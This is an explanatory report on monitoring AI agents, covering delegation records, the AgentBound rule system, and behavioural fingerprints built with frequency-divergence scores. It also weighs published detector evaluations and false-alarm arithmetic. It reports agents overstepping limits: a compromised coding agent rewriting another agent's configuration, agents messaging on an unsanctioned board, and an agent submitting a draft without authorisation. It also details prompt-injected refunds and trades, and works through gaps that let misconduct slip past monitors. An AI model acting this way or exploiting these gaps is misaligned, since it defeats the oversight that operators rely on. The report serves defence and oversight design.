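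Checking requests only at a single gateway leaves a similar gap. In Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*, Michael Schwartz of the software company Gluu argues that this means trusting all traffic beyond the gateway. He wants each service to check requests and log its decisions. That closes the gap but produces many more logs, which someone has to connect and read.

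Even when the records survive, an attacker may be able to combine them wrongly. Bucci and colleagues describe a system that signed an authorisation and a request as separate documents, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid authorisation. The developers fixed this by making one signature cover both. For the refund, one signature should cover the delegation, order number, amount and recipient.

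Agents can also influence each other without delegating anything. Kolhe reports security researcher Johann Rehberger's finding that a compromised coding agent can change the configuration file of another agent on the same project. The next time someone uses the second agent, it runs the attacker's code. A delegation chain would show only that a user started the second agent, because the first agent passed it no authority.

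Agents can also pass messages through shared documents, ticket comments and calendar entries, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. An investigator therefore needs a record of everything each agent read and wrote, including files. Agents should not be able to change each other's configuration without a person's approval.

Cloudflare's proposal goes further by reducing a task's permissions based on what its agents have already handled. For example, the financial assistant might lose permission to trade after receiving text from an outside agent. This rule is harder to apply to Alice's planning agent, which has to read customers' emails to do its job. After each email, the shop could instead limit the agent to refunds on that customer's orders.

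### When nobody reviewed the payment

A long chain can contain several approvals even though no one approved the final action. Suppose Alice approves the instruction "settle last week's approved refunds". The planning agent turns it into a list of orders, the billing agent turns the list into payments, and the currency agent chooses an exchange rate. If the planning agent includes an order from the wrong week, each later agent may do its part correctly and the payments will still include one Alice didn't intend.

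Bucci and colleagues give a real example from standards work. An AI agent and a person wrote an Internet-Draft and submitted it through an open route on GitHub, a site for sharing code, without the working group's authorisation. The access record showed a valid contributor. An automated notification, not a review, revealed the submission.

Asking a person to approve every refund doesn't solve this, because 1,000 refunds a day at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours. Bucci and colleagues expect people facing so many requests to grant broad authority to stop the interruptions. If the shop reviews only large refunds and refunds to a new account, and these make up 3% of the total, approvals take 15 minutes a day. The approval screen should take the amount and recipient directly from the pending tool call, because a misled agent's summary may be wrong.

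The record should list separately who approved the delegation and who approved the payment. The payment approver can be left blank for a routine $10 refund, but a blank should block a $9,000 refund to a new account.

### AgentBound's rules and receipts

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a system called AgentBound that checks whether an authorised action should happen in the current circumstances. It combines three kinds of rule. For an $80 refund, they might give these results:

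| Source | Question | Result for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated authorisation | Does the agent have permission? | Permit: refunds up to $100 |
| Owner's signed rules | Does the owner want a check here? | Review: a customer's email prompted this refund |
| Site's action contract | What does the action change, and can anyone reverse it? | Review: the payment is irreversible |

The strictest result applies, so this refund waits for a person's approval. All conditions apply together, and a person's approval can't override a refusal by the authorisation check. If the billing agent's limit were $50, Alice's approval in the review step would not let it pay $80.

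AgentBound then produces a receipt containing the action, the delegation's identifier, the version of each set of rules, and the results. The agent signs the receipt first, and AgentBound then adds a signature covering both the receipt and the agent's signature. An auditor can later run the same action through the same rules and check that the decision matches.

For agents that run on a schedule, AgentBound separates long-term permission from permission to act. The owner signs a standing delegation, which does not authorize any action by itself. Before each run, AgentBound uses it to create a short-lived task delegation under the owner's latest rules. If Alice's manager changes the refund policy on Tuesday afternoon, Tuesday night's run follows the new policy. Cancelling the standing delegation prevents new runs, but the shop still has to stop any run already under way.

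AgentBound isn't designed to detect prompt injection, but it can still block the resulting action if a rule covers it. A rule requiring confirmation for every share purchase would have stopped Unit 42's trade, whatever caused it. Without such a rule, AgentBound would permit the trade and produce a valid receipt for it. A receipt also can't show that the facts given to the rules were true. If a misled agent reports that no customer email was involved, the auditor's replay will repeat the same wrong decision.

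Kaul and colleagues define a benchmark for the system but report no results yet. It measures accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct) and the escape rate (the share of rule violations the system lets through). Accuracy alone could mislead a buyer, because in a test of 1,000 actions with 20 violations, a system that permits everything is 98% accurate but has an escape rate of 100%.

Each test case comes with its rules already written, so even a good escape rate would show only that AgentBound applies its rules correctly. It wouldn't show whether Alice's rules cover the refunds she would object to. The shop can test this separately by applying the rules to past refunds, including all those the finance department later judged wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones the rules would have held back.

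## Building a behavioural fingerprint

A behavioural fingerprint can flag misconduct that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a billing agent that starts paying refunds before looking up the orders. A person or another control then decides whether the change in behaviour matters.

### From user profiles to program profiles

The method comes from intrusion detection, the search for attackers who are already inside a computer system. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) proposed keeping a profile of each user's normal activity. Software compares each new log entry with that user's profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports anomalies. It may detect a thief who logs in with an accountant's password and opens files the accountant never used.

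Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead of people. They recorded system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. They paired each call with the calls one, two and three places after it. In their worked example, a normal run of eight calls gives 18 pairs. If the fourth call changes from `mmap` to `open`, 4 of the 18 pairs don't appear in the normal record, a mismatch rate of 22%.

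The researchers mainly studied sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent it 112 test messages that covered as many normal situations as possible, including forwarded and bounced mail. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs of calls, counting calls up to five places apart. In a shorter run, almost no new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 calls.

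Forrest and colleagues expected a program's system calls to form stable patterns because most programs' code is static, so the calls occur at fixed places in it. An agent's harness is also static code, but its language model may take different steps to process two identical refunds. An agent's fingerprint therefore has to tolerate variation, as a profile of a human user's habits does. It will probably work best for an agent with a narrow job.

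### Choosing what to record

The first step is to choose features, the aspects of behaviour that the harness records. For the billing agent, they might be these:

| Feature | What the harness records | A change worth checking |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Each tool's share of all calls | First use of the tool that edits bank details |
| Order | Which call follows which | Payment before the order lookup |
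| Resources | Whose orders and accounts the calls touch | Lookups for customers who never asked for a refund |
| Rate and cost | Calls, tokens and money per hour | 400 refunds in an hour instead of 40 |
| Contacts | Which agents exchange messages or tasks | Messages to the payroll agent |

The useful measurements depend on the agent's job. AWS suggests tracking outgoing emails and lookups across customers for a support agent, commits (saved code changes) and commands for a coding agent, and queries and joins between database tables for a data-analysis agent. It also suggests scoring the quality of an agent's work, for example by checking whether it uses the tools expected for its job. A sudden drop in those scores may come before any change in call rates or errors.

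The level of detail in the harness's action labels matters as much as the choice of features. If the harness labels every payment "refund", the profile won't show when the agent switches to a different bank account. Two labels, "refund to original card" and "refund to another account", would make the switch visible. But if the label includes the full account number, almost every refund will count as a new kind of action, and the software will flag the agent constantly.

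Recording whose data a call touched usually takes extra code, because the tool's name doesn't show it. In agentnorm, a small open-source package, the operator supplies a function that extracts the customer or organisation from each call. Without that function, the package can't detect access to another customer's data. If the function returns "unknown", the package treats the call as legitimate, because its developers consider a false alarm worse than a missed violation. The operator should count how often this happens.

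### How the Toolkit compares frequencies

The Agent Governance Toolkit uses only the share of each action. Microsoft's draft identity specification calls the method regime detection and gives these default steps:

1. Divide the agent's recorded actions into recent ones, from the last hour, and a baseline from the last 30 days.
2. Continue only if there are at least 10 actions in total, with at least 5 in each group.
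3. Calculate each action's share of both groups.
4. Calculate the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the recent shares depart from the baseline.
5. Raise an alert if the result exceeds 0.5.

The formula is:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) ÷ Q(i))

P(i) is action i's share of the recent actions, Q(i) is its share of the baseline, and Σ adds up the results for all actions. If the two shares are the same for every action, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the score is 0. An action absent from the last hour adds nothing to the sum.

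An action that never occurred in the baseline would cause a division by zero, so the Toolkit adds 10⁻¹⁰ (one ten-billionth). Suppose the billing agent performs 20 actions in an hour. Nineteen follow its usual mix, and one is its first-ever change to a customer's bank details. The new action contributes 0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 1.00. The other actions make up 95% of the total instead of 100%, so they contribute 0.95 × ln(0.95) ≈ −0.05. The score is 0.95, which triggers an alert.

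If the agent performs 50 actions in that hour, the same change of bank details contributes 0.02 × ln(0.02 ÷ 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.38. The other 49 actions contribute −0.02, so the score is 0.36 and there is no alert. A single change triggers an alert only if the agent performs 36 or fewer actions in the hour. In a busy hour with 250 actions, the agent could change bank details six times without an alert.

Changes in the mix of familiar actions score much lower. The table assumes a baseline of half order lookups and half payments:

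| The billing agent's last hour | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Usual mix | 0 | No |
| One new action among 20 | 0.95 | Yes |
| One new action among 50 | 0.36 | No |
| Skips nine lookups in ten | 0.39 | No |
| Skips every lookup | 0.69 | Yes |
| Pays before looking up the order | 0 | No |
| Makes ten times as many lookups and payments | 0 | No |
| Sends a payment to the wrong account | 0 | No |

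The last three score zero because the shares of each action haven't changed. The profile counts only actions, and the recipient of a payment is an argument of the call, so a new recipient doesn't affect the score unless the harness includes something about the recipient in the action's label.

The method is also poor at detecting when an agent stops performing a step. If an action normally makes up a share b of the total and the agent stops performing it, while the other actions keep their relative proportions, the score is −ln(1 − b). If the agent stopped running a fraud check that normally accounts for 10% of its actions, the score would rise only to 0.11. A missing step triggers an alert only if it normally accounts for more than 39% of actions.

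A simple rule can cover some of these gaps. Aegis' *Anomaly Detection*, the documentation of a small open-source project, describes a detector that flags an agent's first use of any action, however many other actions surround it. Its example settings also flag a rate five times the agent's average, or a burst of more than 10 actions within 60 seconds. The operator of a billing agent that normally pays one refund a second would have to raise the burst limit.

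The change of bank details also counts as new only until the hour ends, when it becomes part of the baseline. If the baseline contains 10,000 actions and the agent changes bank details once more among 20 actions, the score is 0.26 and there is no alert. Someone therefore has to investigate the first alert, because a repeat may not trigger another.

The minimum counts leave another gap. A billing agent that starts running at 3 a.m. and makes four payments in an hour has too few recent actions to compare with its fingerprint, though a refund cap still applies to those payments.

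The draft leaves open some details that change the scores. It doesn't give the base of the logarithm or make clear whether the software adds 10⁻¹⁰ to the shares or to the raw counts. Its instruction to "partition" the actions suggests that the baseline excludes the last hour, but "last 30 days", read literally, would include it. The figures above assume natural logarithms, 10⁻¹⁰ added to the shares and a baseline that excludes the last hour.

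An installer can check with a test agent. Give it 100 order lookups dated yesterday, then 19 lookups and one change of bank details within the last hour, and set the threshold to 0 so that any difference produces an alert. The alert record includes the score:

| Score | Logarithm | 10⁻¹⁰ goes on | Baseline includes the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Natural | Shares | No |
| 1.18 | Natural | Counts | No |
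| 1.37 | Base 2 | Shares | No |
| 0.05 | Natural | Shares | Yes |

The 0.05 result is the worrying one because this new action would not trigger an alert at the normal threshold. The detector is more sensitive with base-2 logarithms, which raise the score for one new action in 50 from 0.36 to 0.52.

The same test should confirm that the alert reaches somebody. The draft requires the Toolkit to ignore errors in the code that receives alerts, so that a fault there doesn't spread. If the code that pages Alice's manager crashes, the page never arrives and nothing reports the failure. When the page does arrive, the underlying record contains the recent and baseline frequencies, so an investigator can see which action raised the score.

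### Collecting a baseline and setting the threshold

AWS warns that generic thresholds produce either false alarms or missed detections, because a coding agent and a retrieval agent (one that answers questions by searching documents) behave very differently. Under the Toolkit's formula, a shared baseline can trigger alerts on normal behaviour and miss an attack. Suppose the retrieval agent only searches, the coding agent only runs commands, and the shared baseline contains equal numbers of both actions. A normal hour for the retrieval agent scores 0.69 and triggers an alert. If an attacker gets the retrieval agent to run a command once in every 20 actions, the score falls to 0.49 and the alert stops. With its own baseline, the retrieval agent would score 0 in the normal hour and 0.95 during the attack.

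Forrest and colleagues found a similar separation between ordinary programs. When they compared other programs with sendmail's record, roughly 5% to 32% of the pairs didn't match, depending on the program. Each record covered one program in one version and configuration. An agent's baseline should likewise cover one role and one combination of model, prompt and tools. After Alice's company switches the billing agent to a new model, the old baseline no longer applies.

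*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) describes collecting a program's normal behaviour both by exercising as many of its normal uses as possible and by tracing it in real use. For the billing agent, the test runs would include full and partial refunds, foreign currencies, already refunded orders, and a payment service that is down. Live logs contain cases nobody thought to test, but they may also contain misconduct, which would then count as normal.

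It makes sense to use both the exercised cases and live logs. The shop can start with the cases, add a few weeks of logs, and have someone review every rare action before it enters the baseline. A 30-day baseline also has seasonal gaps. At the end of November it contains no January returns, so the shop should expect more flags in January or add records from the previous January.

The shop then sets the threshold. The draft gives no reason for 0.5, and the shop can choose a better value for an agent from that agent's own history. It can score each past working hour against the 30 days before it. With eight working hours on 22 days, that gives 176 scores a month. If staff have time to investigate two flags a month, they can start with a threshold between the second and third highest scores. They should first read the logs for the highest-scoring hours, in case one contains a real problem.

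A measure such as refunds per hour may need a threshold that changes over time. If refunds double every Monday, a fixed limit will be too low for Mondays or too high for other days. AWS recommends software that learns the normal range and adjusts it as the values vary.

### An agent with no history

A new billing agent has no baseline, and the Toolkit's minimum of five baseline actions is far too small to provide one. Suppose the agent spends its first hour looking up five orders while it waits for approvals. If its first payment is one of ten actions in the next hour, the score is about 2, four times the threshold, even though the agent is doing the job the shop installed it to do.

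*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a design for governing agents at runtime, suggests borrowing a baseline for a new agent from agents with similar goals. If none exists, the system starts with conservative thresholds and runs general anomaly checks while it collects data to refine them. The shop already has ten billing agents, so an eleventh with the same tools could start with their combined record. If it also has a new currency-conversion tool, the shop should add examples of that tool's normal use, or the first conversion will look like an intrusion.

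A borrowed baseline describes what other agents did. Until the new agent has a few weeks of its own records, the shop can give it a lower refund cap and require approval for unusual payments. Those limits work from the first call because they need no history.

### What order, goals and contacts add

Frequency counts are only one way to build a fingerprint. Sequence models record the order of actions, goal-conditioned profiles keep a separate baseline for each kind of task, and interaction graphs record which agents communicate. In the table below, each method uses only the names of actions or agents, and the goal-conditioned profile compares frequencies:

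| Change in behaviour | Frequencies | Sequences | Goals | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use of a tool | If frequent enough | Yes | If frequent enough | No |
| Pays before looking up the order | No | Yes | No | No |
| Looks up and pays orders during a task that should only read them | No | No | Yes | No |
| Sends its usual number of messages, but to a new agent | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pays the wrong account | No | No | No | No |

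A direct check is simpler than any of these for catching a payment to the wrong account. The payment tool can compare the recipient with the card on the original order and block the payment if they don't match.

**Sequences.** The billing agent normally looks up an order, pays it and records the result. If it starts paying before looking up, the frequencies stay the same, but the baseline doesn't contain the pair "pay, look up", so Forrest's method would count a mismatch. Forrest and colleagues also suggested refining the method with a Markov chain, which stores how often each call follows another. If only 2 of 1,000 past payments had no lookup just before them, one such payment is unusual, and twenty in a row are very unlikely to be chance.

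Sequences are harder to compare when an agent handles several orders at once. Its log may contain "look up 1042, look up 1043, pay 1043, pay 1042", which is harmless but looks irregular. The harness should use the task identifiers in the activity trace to separate the log by task before it compares sequences.

Wang and colleagues' system compares the order and frequency of recent events with a learned baseline and also checks events against written rules. Each rule is a finite-state machine, a small program that moves between named states as events arrive. In their example, a bank transfer moves the machine from "idle" to "pending approval", and the machine reports a violation if a manager doesn't approve the transfer within 60 seconds. Such a rule works from an agent's first day because it needs no baseline, but it covers only sequences that someone wrote down. The harness must also hold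 the transfer during those 60 seconds, since otherwise the machine would report the violation after the money has gone.

Suppose the billing agent divides its work equally between two goals, settling refunds and reconciling accounts. Half its actions are payments and half are order lookups when it settles refunds, but it only looks up orders when it reconciles accounts. A shared baseline is then 75% lookups and 25% payments. If the agent makes one payment among 20 actions while reconciling accounts, it scores 0.14 against the shared baseline. It scores 0.95 against a baseline for reconciliation alone, where the payment is a new action.

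The software has to identify which goal applies. A hijacked agent could claim to be settling refunds and so select the baseline that makes its payments look normal. Wang and colleagues therefore compare a declared change of goal with the agent's behaviour and with outside information before adopting a new baseline. Alice's company could take the goal from the task record that the harness created, which the agent can't edit. Separate baselines also divide the data, so it may take a year to build a useful baseline for a task that runs once a month.

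*MI9* measures differences in the frequency and order of events with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This compares the recent shares and the baseline shares with their average M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

An action that occurs in either group also occurs in the average, so the calculation never divides by zero and doesn't need a tiny number to prevent it. With natural logarithms, the result can't exceed 0.69. The two measures rank the same events differently. One new action among 20 scores 0.95 on the Toolkit's measure and 0.02 on this one, while skipping every lookup scores 0.69 on the Toolkit's measure and 0.22 on this one. An operator who switches to this measure but keeps the threshold of 0.5 would miss both events.

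For continuous quantities such as response time and resource use, Wang and colleagues use the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the recent and baseline values together and checks whether the recent ones cluster towards one end. The shop could apply the same test to refund amounts. If refunds usually range from $10 to $100 and this afternoon's all lie between $90 and $100, the test would detect the shift even though every refund is within the limit.

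**Contacts.** In an interaction graph, each agent is a point, and a line joins two agents that exchange messages or tasks. The baseline might contain lines from the planning agent to ten billing agents. If a billing agent starts writing to the payroll agent, a new line appears, even though "send message" still makes up the usual share of its actions. The graph can also reveal a change across the whole group, such as when the ten billing agents, which normally communicate only with the planning agent, suddenly all contact each other.

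The harness can draw these lines only from contacts it logs, including those through shared documents. *MI9* records when agents message each other, create subordinate agents or ask for human help.

Adding up the agents' activity is simpler but provides less information. In an example Microsoft published in May 2026, the Toolkit limits all agents in a workflow to a combined 100 calls. Ten agents that make 15 calls each would exceed that limit, even if 15 is normal for each one. The total doesn't show which agent contacted which, so a billing agent could write to the payroll agent without affecting the total.

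Graph methods have also been studied less than defences for single agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most of the systems they describe have a single agent and that few benchmarks test attacks through messages between agents. The Toolkit's draft contains an interaction graph, but uses it to lower the trust scores of agents that have dealt with a misbehaving one. An operator who wants an alert when the billing agent first writes to the payroll agent could start with a list of permitted pairs and flag any message between other pairs.

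## How reliably fingerprints detect misconduct

Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.81% of violations in a test of about 1,000 scenarios. This figure isn't enough reason for a company to let a fingerprint stop agents automatically, because the test doesn't measure the fingerprint on its own, and misconduct is much rarer in real use than in a test.

### What the MI9 test measured

MI9 combines six mechanisms:

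- A risk index scores each agent's autonomy, adaptability and continuity, which determines how closely MI9 monitors it.
- A logging format records plans, goals and memory use as well as tool calls and messages.
- Continuous authorisation checks permissions again when an agent's goal or situation changes.
- Finite-state machines compare the order of events with written rules.
- A drift detector provides the behavioural fingerprint.
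- Graduated containment restricts an agent in four steps, from closer monitoring to isolation.

The researchers, most of them at Barclays, tested MI9 on 1,033 invented scenarios from finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries, of which 671 contained an attack and 362 were harmless. They compared it with two existing monitoring tools, OpenTelemetry and LangSmith, each paired with a rule checker called Open Policy Agent.

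| Measure | MI9 | OpenTelemetry | LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.81% | 93.98% | 68.52% |
| Published "false positive rate" | 0.0121% | 0.0242% | 0% |
| Attempted violations blocked | 57.8% | 11.6% | 2.0% |

MI9 detected 99.81% of violations but blocked only 58% of attempts. The results don't show how much each of its six mechanisms contributed. A written rule about approvals could have caught many of the violations without the drift detector, so the detection rate can't be attributed to the fingerprint.

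Wang and colleagues calculate their "false positive rate" by dividing false alarms by all alarms, whereas the usual rate divides them by the number of harmless cases. Suppose a monitor raises 671 correct alarms and 8 false ones in this test. The published method gives 1.2% (8 of 679), but the monitor has flagged 2.2% of the harmless scenarios (8 of 362). The published figure also depends on how common attacks are, and they made up 65% of the test scenarios. In a shop where almost every refund is legitimate, a far larger share of the same monitor's alarms would be false.

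Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the test scenarios and scored the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the monitoring logs. MI9's rules are meant to run as ordinary code, but the scores apparently reflect logs written by a language model, not the output of that code on a working agent. The comparison also favoured MI9 because the other two tools didn't receive the events about goals and memory, where most violations begin according to Wang and colleagues.

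Synthetic scenarios are useful for rehearsing attacks that few companies have recorded. But they can't show how often a real agent's harmless but unusual behaviour would trigger an alarm, because real logs contain unusual customers and half-finished upgrades that the prompt writers didn't anticipate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 still needs validation in live use.

### Tests on recorded agent runs

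Three evaluations from 2026 use recordings of agents that actually called tools, though on benchmark tasks. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad session above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested whether a detector needs to read the content of tool calls. The main dataset had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. A detector that used only tool names, response lengths and a short code computed from the arguments scored 0.64, while one that read the arguments and responses scored 0.917. This suggests that a fingerprint like the Toolkit's, which counts only the names of actions, would detect attacks poorly.

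Zavrak's best detector caught 92.7% of all attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 7.1%. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because every attack in the dataset targeted one model while the normal sessions came from eight, so the detector may partly have learned that model's style. Even the detector that read the content caught only 37% of attacks that changed nothing except a tool's input, such as a file path, though this figure is imprecise because there were only 57 such attacks.

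Zavrak also found that a common way of splitting the data inflates results. When the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, the detector that did not use content scored 0.898 instead of 0.64, because it had learned which tools belonged to which task. A buyer should ask a vendor whether the test tasks were new to the detector.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions, and tested them on recorded runs of five models in AgentDojo, a benchmark of hijacking attacks. The detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. One of them scored 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo.

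Unlike these detectors, which were trained on labelled attacks, a fingerprint is built only from normal behaviour. The closest test of a fingerprint is in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), which built a baseline from successful runs of a customer-service agent and measured how far other runs departed from it. It looked for silent failures, in which the agent stops before the job is done but reports no error, so the results apply to misconduct only by analogy.

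In the main test of 660 runs, a baseline built from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes before each action) scored 0.787. A baseline built from the text of the runs scored 0.551, less than the 0.716 scored by counting the steps in each run. Most companies that rent a model can't read its activations, so they would have to use the text. They should check that any fingerprint they buy does better than a step count.

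### When misconduct is rare

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) explains why a detector with good test results can still produce mostly false alarms. When attacks are rare, even a small error rate on the many harmless events can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose 1 agent session in 10,000 is bad, and a fingerprint flags 95% of bad sessions and 1% of good ones. A million sessions contain 100 bad ones and 999,900 good ones. The fingerprint flags 95 bad sessions and 9,999 good ones, so the share of flags that are correct is:

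95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

Better detection hardly helps. If the fingerprint caught all 100 bad sessions, the share would rise only to 0.99%. A lower false-alarm rate makes much more difference:

| False-alarm rate | False flags per million sessions | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

For half the flags to be correct, the fingerprint can flag only about 1 good session in 10,500. Even then, the people who answer the alarms may not trust them. Axelsson cites studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggest that most people no longer trust an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

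Confirming a low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no false alarms in n harmless sessions, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. The 362 harmless scenarios in the MI9 test could therefore show, at best, that the rate was below about 0.8%. Confirming a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm, which is as many refunds as Alice's shop handles in a month.

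The next table applies the same arithmetic to the measured detectors, on the optimistic assumption that their detection and false-alarm rates would stay the same in real use.

| Detector | False flags per correct one if 1 session in 100 is bad | If 1 in 10,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Example above (95% detection, 1% false alarms) | 1 | 105 |
| Zavrak's best detector, main dataset | 8 | 770 |
| Naagarajan and Streif's combined detector (failed runs) | 16 | 1,600 |
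| Abbasi and colleagues' detector using tool counts and behaviour | 25 | 2,500 |

The detector in the last row has a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.879. Abbasi and colleagues found that bad sessions made up between 16% and 86% of the test data in 11 published evaluations, none of which varied that share. A buyer can correct for this by asking for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, then repeating the calculation with a realistic share of bad sessions.

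### Too few actions to compare

The Toolkit's draft adds false alarms of its own, because it compares an agent with its baseline after as few as five recent actions. Suppose an agent normally uses four actions equally often and in random order, and its behaviour hasn't changed. Five actions can occur in 4⁵ = 1,024 equally likely sequences. The score depends on how often each action appears:

| How the five actions divide | Sequences | Score | Alert above 0.5 |
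|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 4 | 1.39 | Yes |
| Four and one | 60 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Three and two | 120 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Three, one and one | 240 | 0.44 | No |
| Two, two and one | 360 | 0.33 | No |
| Two, one, one and one | 240 | 0.05 | No |

The top three rows add up to 184 sequences, so the Toolkit would raise a false alarm 18% of the time. An agent performing five actions an hour would cause about 32 false alarms in a month of 176 working hours. If the software uses base-2 logarithms, which the draft allows, the fourth row also exceeds the threshold and the false alarm rate rises to 41%.

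The rate falls quickly with more data, from 1.5% with 10 recent actions to about 0.02% with 20. An operator can therefore check the last 20 actions, however long they took, instead of the last hour. But a slow agent may take most of a day to produce 20 actions, so a change in its behaviour will take longer to show.

Real agents don't choose actions at random, so the true rate can be higher or lower. An agent that always performs its four actions in the same order will never trigger this alert, while one that works in batches, with many lookups followed by many payments, will trigger it often. Alerts that cluster in quiet hours and disappear when someone scores a longer period indicate a small-sample problem.

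The choice of threshold can also determine which agents get flagged. *Recursive Governance* (2026) compared two ways of setting the threshold in a simulated group of agents. Three normally behaving agents exceeded the threshold by more than 20% under one method, but were at least 17% below it under the other.

### When normal behaviour changes

A flag shows that something changed but not why. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that should respond within 200 milliseconds but takes 220. The cause could be a change in the model, competition for computing resources or malicious tampering.

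A new model, tool or task can trigger flags, so if flags start within an hour of a software release, the release is the likely cause. Naagarajan and Streif simulated a small change by making their agent's choices more random. Their detector's score fell from 0.818 to 0.793 with the old baseline and recovered to 0.814 with a new one. New tools can affect detectors more. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of more than about half the tools in their test data, some detectors fell below others they had outranked.

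Changes to the harness can also cause false alerts. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), which describes a drift detector for working agents, reports false alerts from routine system messages that contained words such as "timeout". Filtering out those messages cut false alerts by an estimated 80% in the developers' own sessions.

Alice's company should run each new version on its recorded test cases before release and have someone review what changed. If it instead resets the baseline in response to a burst of flags after a release, any misconduct that began at the same time then counts as normal behaviour.

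A fingerprint can miss misconduct that was already present in its baseline. On the Toolkit's measure, the billing agent's first change of bank details scores 0.95 if it is one of 20 actions. But if someone had been misusing the agent all month, so that 1% of its baseline actions were such changes, the same event would score 0.04. An installer can check for this by replaying a known bad session against the baseline. If the score is low, the baseline may already contain similar conduct.

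Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs to a baseline meant to contain only successful runs. When failures made up 30% of the baseline, the text-based detector's score fell from 0.857 to 0.753. The detector that used internal activations was unaffected, probably because most steps in a failed run look normal.

A baseline that always covers the last 30 days can miss slow drift because it moves along with the agent. Suppose half the billing agent's actions are order lookups and half are payments, and the share of lookups falls by one percentage point a day. After 50 days the agent skips every lookup, but its score against the moving baseline has never exceeded 0.17. Against a fixed baseline from before the drift, the score would pass 0.5 once lookups fell below 5% of actions and would end at 0.69. The shop should also compare the agent with an approved baseline that doesn't move. If the score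 against the moving baseline stays flat while the score against the fixed one rises, the agent is drifting.

Drift can also begin before a baseline exists. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) cites a simulation of 847 workflows by Rath, in which drift began after a median of 73 interactions. If each refund counts as one interaction, a billing agent that handles 100 refunds a day would reach that point on its first day.

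Agents that share a model can all change together. Alice's ten billing agents use the same model, so if an update makes them all skip lookups, comparing each agent with the other nine won't reveal the change. Comparing each with its own past will produce ten flags, but these are evidence of only one change. When this happens, every agent's score rises at about the same time. Keeping one agent on the old version for a few days gives the shop something to compare the others with.

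### Harmful actions that look ordinary

Some misconduct leaves the pattern of behaviour unchanged. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, tested an agent against a "behavioural twin", a harmless program that ran the same script and connected to the network in the same way. The two differed only in the remote service they contacted, so a detector that looks only at behaviour must flag both or neither.

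Alice's shop has the same difficulty when a customer's email tricks the billing agent into paying an $80 refund that the shop doesn't owe. The agent follows the same steps as for any other refund, so checking the order against the refund policy is more useful than checking whether the agent behaved as usual.

A detector can also miss a single bad action in a long session. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes an early version of a detector that averaged all the steps in a session and then looked for unusual averages. It performed poorly because averaging diluted the one abnormal step. Scoring each step separately avoids this, but every extra score adds another chance of a false alarm. If errors are independent and the false-alarm rate is 1% per step, a harmless session of 50 steps has about a 39% chance of at least one flag.

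In all these cases, the misconduct happens to resemble normal work. An agent that could imitate its own baseline would also evade detection by a fingerprint.

### Ranking cases for review

Even with these numbers, flags can help reviewers choose which sessions to read. In the example with 95% detection and 1% false alarms, a flag raises the chance that a session is bad from 0.01% to 0.94%. That is too low to justify halting an agent, but a reviewer who reads flagged sessions will find bad ones 94 times as often as one who picks sessions at random.

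Whether checking every flag is worth the effort depends on the number of refunds. At 1,000 refunds a day, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about ten flags a day. If each takes five minutes to check, staff would spend about 50 minutes a day on them. One refund in 10,000 is bad, so staff would expect to find a bad one roughly every ten days. Halting the billing agent at every flag would stop it about ten times a day, nearly always because of a false alarm. Holding only the flagged refunds until someone has checked them would delay about ten customers a day.

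Zavrak's best detector has a 7.1% false-alarm rate, which would give the same shop 71 false alarms a day, or almost six hours of checking. Staff could instead sort the refunds by score and check only the top ten. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their own detector this way and setting the number of alerts to what the team can handle. Bad refunds further down the list would go through, so the shop still needs its cap on payments.

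*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in older security systems. Acting on every signal is wasteful because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. Alice could use a simple version by waiting for a second flag before restricting the agent. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur only once in 10,000 pairs of sessions. In practice they often share a cause, such as a new product line, so the improvement will be smaller. Waiting also works poorly for large payments, since the agent may send another before the second flag appears.

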